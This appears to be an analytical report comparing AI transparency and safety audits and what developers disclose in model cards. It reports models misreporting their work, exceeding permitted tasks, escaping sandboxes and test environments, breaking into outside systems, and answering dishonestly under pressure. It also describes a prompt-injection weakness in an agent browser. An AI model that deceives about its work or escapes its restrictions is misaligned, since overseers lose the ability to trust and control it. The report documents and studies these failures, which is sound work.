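The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The reports that the team wrote averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for those the companies wrote. This gap exists partly because outsiders cannot find what a company has never published, and partly because of differences between the companies. On six indicators that depend on something anyone can look up, such as terms of use or a change log, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

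This matters most for Mistral, which wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its 37-point loss therefore reflects both less openness and less help for the scorers. Mistral also changed its flagship from Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, to Medium 3, whose weights are private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic didn't write a report either, but it responded at length to the team's draft and lost only 5 points. Meta and OpenAI both submitted reports and still fell by 29 and 14 points, so non-participation can't explain their results.

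The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs told the team in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens of text, but in 2025 it gave no figure. The rule had not become stricter. The original indicators, copied in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, require the size of the data to one significant figure, as does the 2025 version. AI21 Labs also stopped reporting its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, even though it has the third-highest score.

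OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier, which it had identified in 2024 as Microsoft Azure. It also published less about how it enforces its usage policies. The GPT-4 system card described OpenAI's human reviewers, its automated detection, and the warnings, suspensions and bans that followed. The o3 card includes little beyond a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful content that Llama 2 should avoid, such as help with terrorism or self-harm, but it published no equivalent for Llama 4, which it released without a technical report.

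These examples show that some companies became less open, but not by how much, because Wan and colleagues chose them as illustrations and give no total. A fairer measure would be the change on the nine identical indicators for the nine companies in both editions, which is only 81 comparisons. Until someone publishes that, the most defensible reading is that Meta, Mistral and OpenAI disclosed less than before, IBM and Writer disclosed more, and the other four changed too little to tell whether the difference came from their behaviour or from the test. The data don't support the claim that the industry's openness fell by 17 points.

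### What companies disclose about risk tests

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. In the detailed results, 12 of the 13 companies earned the point for capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned it for risk evaluations. This may be consistent with the abstract, because a company can publish several risk tests and still fail the indicator if they cover less than half of the risks it lists. The count of four is the relevant figure for customers who want results on most of a model's known risks.

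| What the company must disclose | Companies that earned the point (of 13) |
|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The level of risk that would delay or change a release | 7 |
| The parties it contracted to assess risks | 5 |
| Test results for most of its listed risks, at release | 4 |
| Test results before and after adding safeguards | 3 |
| Who tested the model before release, and on what terms | 2 |
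| The code and prompts needed to repeat the risk tests | 1 |

The paper doesn't state how many companies earned the point for outside testing before release, but its other results imply that two did. The 13 companies earned 21 points in total on the five risk indicators, and 19 of those came from the other four indicators. The remaining two must belong to IBM, which earned all five points, and Writer, which has one point that the other four indicators don't account for. These two points may not mean that outsiders tested the models, because a company can also earn the point by stating that no outside body did.

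Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. Only IBM released the code and prompts for its risk evaluations, and no company did so for tests of its safeguards. Anthropic had released or used public versions of some tests, but the index requires this for all of them. Anthropic told the Stanford team that it keeps others private because publishing them could be dangerous, or because the questions might end up in the training data of future models. Both objections are reasonable for a test about making pathogens, but they are weaker for a test of whether a model invents citations, where the danger is slight and a developer could publish the method and a sample of the questions while keeping the rest private.

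The concern about training data is called train-test overlap. A model that saw a test's questions during training may remember the answers, and its score will then exaggerate its ability. To earn the point on this indicator, a company must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured the overlap. In the sample answer, the overlap is 1.6% for a coding test and 9% for a test of tool use. None of the 13 companies earned the point. The index has no equivalent indicator for safety tests, although a model could also have memorised the right responses to those.

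### Hallucination, deception and the lay reader

None of the 100 indicators mentions hallucination or deception in its name or definition. The closest is indicator 47, the list of risks. Its notes explain that risks can arise from a model's limitations or from problems with its reliability or calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right). Hallucination fits that description well. But the company decides what goes on the list, and the team's sample answer includes neither hallucination nor deception, so a company could in principle score 100 without ever considering either one.

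Some of the companies' answers do cover deception. Anthropic's evidence for its risk evaluation includes the percentage of Claude 4's outputs that were deceptive in one set of tests. The evidence covers topics from bias to biological weapons but gives no result for hallucination, and Anthropic still earned the point. IBM reported a score of 0.87 for "deception" on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better. The test's other categories include violence, substance abuse and explicit content, so the figure probably measures how the model handles harmful requests about deceiving people, not whether it misleads its own user. The results the paper quotes are labelled Granite 3.0, although the team was scoring IBM on Granite 3.3.

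Factual accuracy appears in the sample answers only as an ability. The imaginary company says it trained its model for "retrieval of information and factuality" and reports a matching benchmark result. Such a benchmark measures the share of questions a model answers correctly, but not whether it admits that it doesn't know the rest or makes up answers.

The earlier editions came closer to covering such failures, with separate groups of indicators for risks, limitations and trustworthiness. In 2025 the team merged these into the current group of five indicators, which has a single set of evaluations and uses "risks" to cover all three topics. This removed some duplication, but it also lets a company satisfy the risk indicators with tests for weapons, hacking and hate speech alone, and publish nothing about what its model gets wrong in ordinary use.

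The 2023 and 2024 editions also assessed whether lay readers could understand the risks a company described. The 2025 edition has no such indicator. One indicator covers guidance on responsible use, but only for developers who build on the model. A 200-page system card can therefore earn every point for risks even if the people who use the finished product could not understand any of it.

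## Why does the same company rank high in one audit and low in another?

The Atlas and the Stanford index both score what developers disclose. A third major audit, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), also grades what they do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July, and the institute still listed it as current in early December.

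The audits' scores differ most visibly for xAI, the maker of the Grok models. xAI averages about 80% in the Atlas, level with Anthropic. But it scored 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index, tied for last place, and received an F in the Safety Index.

### How the Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Safety Index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers testing for dangerous abilities. Current Harms combines models' results on safety benchmarks with real incidents and a few company practices, such as privacy and military work. Safety Frameworks covers companies' published policies, and Existential Safety covers their plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability is largely about whistleblower protection. The sixth domain is Information Sharing.

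The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and ties to outside testers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and graded the domains closest to their fields.

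The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Risk Assessment grade mostly on outside testing while another could give more weight to the range of risks a company had tested for. The institute converted each letter grade to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score was the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

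| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information Sharing | Current Harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | C- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | No |
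| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

(One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+. Its tables have a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A C also fits the institute's apparent habit of rounding down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ and not the B- that starts at 2.7.)

Letter grades and ranks exaggerate small differences. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, and Z.ai beat Alibaba by 0.01. News reports noted that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh, but fourth and eighth place were only 0.19 points apart in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). xAI's drop in score, from 1.17 to 0.65, is better evidence of a decline than its drop in rank.

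Information Sharing sounds like a grade for documentation, but most of it is something else. Only two of its ten indicators concern technical documents. One is about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), and the other is about behaviour specifications. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both. Five more indicators concern voluntary cooperation:

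- reporting to the G7 countries' Hiroshima process on AI
- signing the EU's code of practice
- making safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe

The remaining three cover incident reporting, whether company leaders speak publicly about extreme risks, and the company's stance on safety legislation.

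None of the ten covers whether a company publishes a model card or reports how often its models hallucinate. The index comes closest to covering hallucination and deception under Current Harms, which includes benchmarks of calibration and of honesty under pressure. These benchmarks test the models themselves, and the Atlas and the Stanford index don't use such tests. But reviewers combine the results with privacy, watermarking, military work and other matters into one letter grade, so a reader can't tell from the grade how a company did on honesty.

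### The three audits side by side

Eight companies appear in both the Stanford index and the Safety Index. Mamirov and colleagues give averages in their text for only a few companies, so the Atlas column below has gaps, and for Google and Alibaba it shows scores for individual models.

| Company | Atlas, late 2025 | Stanford index, 2025 (of 100) | Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 80% | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
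| Google | 68% to 86% (three models) | 41 | C (2.01) |
| OpenAI | – | 35 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | About 80% | 31 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | 61% (one model) | 26 | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | 18 | F (0.33) |
| xAI | About 80% | 14 | F (0.65) |

The last two columns rank the companies more similarly than their letter grades and numerical scores make it appear. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places in both. The rank correlation across the eight companies is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The two columns differ most on DeepSeek, which ranks fourth in the Stanford index and seventh in the Safety Index. The Atlas differs from both by placing xAI and Meta alongside Anthropic.

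Converting the three columns to a common scale and averaging them would be a mistake. xAI's average would fall somewhere in the middle and describe neither its documents nor its conduct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, did something similar when it put evidence about ten models from many kinds of source on seven shared scales, and it cautions that this does not make the underlying methods equivalent.

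### Where xAI's three results come from

Most of the gap between the Atlas and the Stanford index comes from the topics they cover. The Atlas gives 49 of its 100 points to safety evaluations, critical risks and risk mitigations, while only ten of the Stanford index's indicators cover a model's risks and the safeguards built into it. According to the breakdown by Wan and colleagues, xAI earned none of those ten points. It scored 14 points elsewhere: four for releasing its model, three for its policy on the model's behaviour, three for its acceptable use policy, two for safeguards in products and for customers, one for naming its computing supplier and one for publishing capability tests. Earning all ten safety points would have raised its score only to 24, because it disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model or how people use it.

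The timing of the audits matters too. xAI earned nothing for safety in one audit and nearly full marks in the other, and the weights can't explain that difference. The Stanford team scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. The Atlas includes Grok 4, whose model card xAI published that August, and Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the November card for Grok 4.1. So at least some of the documents that earned xAI points in the Atlas did not exist when the Stanford team chose its models.

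The two audits differ here mainly because the Safety Index grades conduct. Newer documents cannot explain the F, because the index used evidence from as late as June 2026. The difference is clearest on child safety. Grok 4 has full marks for child safety evaluations in the Atlas, but the Safety Index reviewers gave xAI an F for Current Harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to produce child sexual abuse material on a mass scale and to make fake nude images of real people, including minors. Both results can be correct, because the Atlas checked whether xAI had written about the subject and the reviewers considered what reportedly happened.

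A company's promises and conduct can also differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI's framework scored 16% overall. It had the second-highest score for describing how its models might cause a catastrophe (31%) and the lowest for measures to reduce the risk (5%). The framework committed xAI to sharing its test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but xAI removed them from the final version.

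A company's cooperation affects its results in the Stanford index and the Safety Index but not in the Atlas, which uses only public material. xAI did not write a report for the Stanford team. That probably hurt its score most on the indicators about how it built its model, because on 59% of those, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. In 2026 xAI also failed to answer the Safety Index survey for the first time since the first edition, and its Information Sharing grade fell from C to D. Not answering hurts a company in two ways, because answering the survey is itself an indicator and the answers supply evidence for other indicators. For example, some of what reviewers knew about whistleblowing policies at Meta and Google DeepMind came from the survey.

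The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, so the bottom four grades are based on less evidence. This doesn't prove that answering raises a grade, since companies with good practices have more reason to answer.

Finally, the audits reward different levels of detail. The Atlas apparently gives full marks for a brief mention, while the Stanford team wanted numerical results for most of the risks a company lists. Safety Index reviewers could judge the quality of disclosures, and one of them found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. Another criticism was that xAI publishes risk thresholds but names nobody with authority to act when a model crosses one, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". An audit that only checked whether thresholds existed would have given xAI credit for them.

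### How a change of weights reverses two companies

DeepSeek and OpenAI show how weights can change the result even when the facts stay the same. The Stanford index has 23 indicators on computing power, basic model information, risks and safeguards. The table lists the points each company earned on them, then totals them in two ways.

| Topic (number of indicators) | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
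| Computing power (9) | 4 | 0 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 0 |
| Risks (5) | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 1 | 4 |
| Total if every indicator is worth 1 point | 9 | 7 |
| Total if risks and safeguards are worth 2 points each | 11 | 14 |

With equal weights, DeepSeek leads OpenAI by nine points to seven. DeepSeek gets seven of its points from technical indicators and two from the ten safety indicators, while OpenAI gets all seven of its points from safety indicators. If the safety indicators count double, OpenAI leads by 14 points to 11. The two companies tie when a safety indicator is worth 1.4 times as much as a technical one, and OpenAI leads at any higher weight.

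Either weighting can be right, depending on what the reader needs. A researcher who wants to estimate what it takes to train a model learns more from DeepSeek's documents, while a hospital that wants to know about risks and safeguards learns more from OpenAI's. Readers can misinterpret a ranking if they don't know whose needs its weights reflect.

The Safety Index has a similar case. xAI did better than Z.ai in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks and got the same letters in three other domains. It ranks below Z.ai because of Current Harms, where it received an F and Z.ai a C-. Without that domain, the two companies would be about level. (The exact order is uncertain because the institute publishes only letters for each domain.)

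Two audits can rank the same companies in opposite order even when they use nearly the same indicators. The Future of Life Institute borrowed the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. They explain that Meta made more explicit commitments to model risks and monitor released products, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's reviewers, however, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The two groups may have disagreed about how much to penalise vague wording, but the institute's reviewers were also grading later documents, including an updated Google DeepMind framework. A gap of one percentage point is also too small to mean much on a scale where researchers choose between "partially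 addressed" at 25% and "moderately addressed" at 50%.

### Objections to the Safety Index

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit how it develops models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral is known for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without an answer.

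One audit scores companies on whether they prevent fine-tuning (further training) from removing a model's safeguards. A company that releases its model's weights for anyone to download can do little to prevent this, but the Stanford index awards a point for releasing them. The same decision can therefore raise a company's score in one audit and lower it in the other.

But the nature of open models doesn't explain most of Mistral's grade. A developer of open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and answer a survey. Mistral promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so by the time of the index. The Stanford index, which on average gives higher scores to companies with open flagships, also gave Mistral a low score, 18 points, for a flagship whose weights are private.

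Chinese companies are also hard to compare with American ones, because American developers often make voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese developers tend to respond to laws, official standards and drafts of both. An index that rewards published company policies may therefore understate what a Chinese company does. The institute acknowledges this problem and gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. This probably helped, but reviewers still had to decide how much credit a company deserves for following the law. The index attributes much of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety.

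The institute lists several limitations. It relies mainly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely says little about them. It cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Because it focuses on documented practices, it may undervalue a company's safety culture. One reviewer described Current Harms as "not a fully representative assessment", because benchmarks miss much of the harm people experience. The institute also accepts that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

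The last problem would be less serious if readers could see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages and selected comments. A C could mean that every reviewer chose a C, or that half chose an A and half an F. Publishing the range of grades would keep the reviewers anonymous and show which averages reflect agreement.

### What a reader can infer from a score

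Each score shows how a company did against one audit's list on the date of that audit. xAI's Atlas result means the public documents for its models at least mention most of the topics on a list weighted towards safety. The Stanford result means xAI disclosed very little about how it built Grok 3, tested it for risks or monitored its use. The F means a panel of experts thought poorly of the company's safety practices and record as of June 2026. None of these results measures how likely Grok is to answer a particular question wrongly, and a buyer who needs to know that would do better to look for a test of it than to rely on the totals.

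Stelling and colleagues point out that a company will score too low if it has strong internal practices but sparse documents, and too high if it makes detailed promises and breaks them. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent checks inside the company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) finds the same limit in scorecards of AI companies generally.

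Agreement among audits is stronger evidence than any one score, but weaker than it seems, because the audits all read many of the same company documents and borrow from one another. Mamirov and colleagues drew on the Stanford index for their list, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators. If a company publishes a false test result, several audits could accept it. Anthropic ranks first in both the Stanford index and the Safety Index among the companies that both cover. This is good evidence that it discloses more than its large rivals, but weaker evidence that its models are safer.

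Agreement between audits matters most when they rely on different kinds of evidence. Mistral's low disclosure scores partly reflect what it has not published, and a second audit of the same documents would add little. Its poor results on safety benchmarks are more informative because they come from tests of its model, not from what Mistral chose to publish.

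## Which models come with little or no safety documentation?

The audits described so far mostly score flagship models from well-known developers, which are the best-documented part of the market. Documentation is much thinner for the agents that companies build on those models, for most Chinese releases, and for some variants and early versions from large Western developers. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may have no model card to read.

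### Agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for example by browsing websites, editing files or sending emails. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. All were general-purpose products that anyone could use, with either a large audience or an important developer. Twelve, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, were chat products with access to tools. Five worked mainly by operating a browser or device, and thirteen were enterprise platforms, on which businesses set up agents for their own work.

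The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and emails with developers, and ran no tests of their own. A second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries in the index.

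| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One case study in the paper mentions only two, but the paper's findings and discussion both list these four.) Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each.

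An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, but the developer may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers also recorded facts only about the agent, not the model it runs on. Almost all of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so an agent with no safety documents may well use a model with a 200-page card.

The underlying model's card is a poor substitute for documentation of the agent, because it doesn't cover what the agent adds. For example, security researchers found in 2025 that Perplexity's Comet browser could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, a weakness called prompt injection. The underlying model affects how often such an attack works, but the damage depends on which accounts the browser can reach and whether it asks the user before acting. Comet needs no further approval once it has started a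 task. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. They warn that documentation for the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

Several companies share responsibility for how an agent on an enterprise platform behaves. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business fill in a template to create an agent that runs on an OpenAI model. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, while those customers have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot discloses that an outside firm tested Breeze's security, but not how the firm tested it or what it found. Enterprise vendors tend to publish data security and privacy certificates instead of such details. These certificates are useful to buyers, but they don't show how often an agent takes a wrong action.

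### Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results from nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

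The researchers counted a release only if they found a figure or substantive conclusion about that model, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. General statements about safety training or testing did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, notes that such a statement differs from a test result that readers can match to a specific release.

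SemiAnalysis also did not count a flagship's results toward the model's other sizes and versions. If a developer released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, the count would include one documented release and seven undocumented ones. This is defensible because a smaller version can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage for developers that release many versions. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and count versions differently. The total also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, two years before OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. The share of current Chinese flagships with safety results could therefore be much higher than 3.6%.

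SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control, but it also cautioned that failing to find a result does not prove that the developer ran no test. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie think tank, explained in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers must run a set of tests and submit them to regulators, and that companies spend most of that effort on political and social content. Customers would therefore learn little about hacking or invented facts even if companies published these results.

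DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, is a typical example of a model with little safety documentation. Its system card doesn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company may have run some and kept the results private, but outsiders had no way to know. This uncertainty is more serious for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Businesses outside China build on such models despite the limited documentation.

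Some Chinese technical papers do disclose failures. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes papers in which agents exploited network access that their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashed the developer's own infrastructure. But Colville also says that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests.

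SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count cannot show how far behind Chinese companies are. The best-known American models have system cards, but there would be gaps among American models too if every version were counted separately.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* says the company described the model as still experimental and said a card would follow once it was stable. That explanation did not apply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also had no card but was no longer experimental. No regulation at the time required a model card by release day.

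Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. The card lacked key results, such as whether testers could get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back the results until the full release. Google denied that it had broken its promises to governments and said a more detailed report would accompany the final version.

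Meta's card for Llama 4, from the same month, was about as short, and Meta published no technical report to supplement it. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had tested and judged below its danger threshold. Customers needed to know whether the newer model was still below that threshold, and they could not learn that from a comparison with o3. When xAI released Grok 4 without a card that July, it said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune.

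On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) wrote that they could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they considered probably the best system in the world for some kinds of biological research and hacking. They had noticed the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro after accidentally running a biology benchmark on it, at a cost of $6,000, instead of on the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro scored noticeably higher than they expected.

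Readers of the post pointed out a likely reason for the missing cards, and the two researchers corrected their text. A Pro version probably runs the same model several times in parallel and selects the best answer. OpenAI had referred users of o3-pro to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same, and it described its safety results for GPT-5 Thinking as "strong proxies" for the Pro version. Relying on the underlying model's results is reasonable for tests of whether a model refuses an obviously harmful request. It is less reasonable for tests of dangerous abilities, because the extra computing is meant to improve performance. OpenAI recognised this when it tested GPT-5's Pro version separately on biology.

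Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also follows several lines of reasoning at once, but Google gave it a separate model card in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google's review found that Deep Think might have reached an early-warning threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. If Google had published a card only for the standard version, readers could have missed this finding.

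When a model version has no card, buyers may fall back on an older one. Ask Sage, a software vendor, lists "no formal card" for xAI's Grok 4.20 in its *Canonical Provider Documentation* and offers the Grok 4.1 card as the closest match. The list could be out of date, so it is weak evidence that xAI never published a card for Grok 4.20. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, describe the later Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with an extensive card.

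### The length and contents of current cards

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take an ordinary reader around two hours. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card for those models ran to 319 pages. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection by the same group. Google published a short model card and a long safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz compared the two in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

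| Document | Length | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, April 2025 | 6 pages | How Google built and tested the model, with few safety results |
| GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | About 28,000 words | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, hallucination and deception tests |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, September 2026 | More than 200 pages | Alignment, abilities, weapons, hacking, model welfare |
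| Gemini 4 Argon model card, October 2026 | 14 pages | Training, benchmarks, intended uses, a short safety summary |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety and security report, October 2026 | 217 pages | Dangerous capabilities, resistance to prompt injection, behaviour under testing |

Google now publishes far more than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it splits the material into two documents, and readers who open only the shorter one, a 14-page model card, will miss much of it. The card lists the model's limitations as hallucinations and other general problems of frontier models, plus occasional slowdowns. It reports that the results of simulated attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds" but gives neither the results nor the thresholds.

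A long document can also be hard to use. Mowshowitz complained that the 217-page report often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. It sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. Comparing developers is harder still. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards contain dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, and that two developers may run the same benchmark with different tools or settings.

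### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user first. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had meanwhile become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to get this balance right.

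The public learned this mainly from an article in The Wall Street Journal. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain told the newspaper the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal article did not name them. Outsiders therefore don't know how often the model misreported its work or what result would have been acceptable. These details would still be useful because OpenAI said it would continue refining the underlying model, and that work could shape later versions of GPT-6.

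Developers can't reasonably be expected to publish a full card for every model they abandon, and safety testing is meant to keep models with poor results from being released. But models can cause harm before release, and a card published on release day would come too late for anyone affected. An experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database in 2026. OpenAI agents also escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In September, after another agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI paused training, testing and other tool use for its most capable systems.

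Anthropic has shown that a developer can document a model without putting it on general sale. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in important software. It still published a system card, which Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* reviews. However, Mythos had outside users who needed the information, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers.

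For other unreleased models, public information is scattered. Anthropic's redacted risk reports cover some of them, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, which described the models' use inside the company, came out only on launch day. Staufer and colleagues describe systems that developers use internally as much more opaque than the products in their index. Regular reports like Anthropic's suit such models better than system cards because they can be published before a launch, although outsiders can't check the redacted parts.

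## What do system cards say about hallucination and deception?

Models lost more points on deception and hallucination than on any other safety-critical topic in the AI Transparency Atlas. Anthropic and OpenAI do test for both, and their cards show fairly well whether a new model is better or worse than the company's last one. The cards are much less useful for comparing two companies' models, because each company chooses its own questions, settings and way of counting errors.

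### What the cards report

The table lists findings from recent safety documents, plus one older result from xAI. A sandbox is an environment where a model can work without reaching other systems.

| Model and date | Test or topic | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox | Using credentials or files placed outside the sandbox | 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios |
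| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Factual questions with nothing to look up | A wrong answer (the model may abstain) | More wrong answers than Mythos 5, but also more correct ones |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Honesty under pressure | Asserting something the model knows is false | Worse than recent Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Summaries of coding work | A dishonest summary | 4.6%, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
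| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Reports on the model's own work | Leaving out a known obstacle | Worse than GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Luna, version of 29 October 2026 | Six measures of factual error | A factual error | Worse than the 7 October version on all six |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Limitations in the model card | – | Hallucination appears as a general problem of frontier models |
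| Grok 4, August 2025 | MASK, 1,000 questions | Contradicting under pressure what the model says in a neutral setting | 43% |

The figures on code summaries come from *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the June system card by the agency Digital Applied. Help Net Security reported the sandbox result, which measures rule-breaking rather than deception itself.

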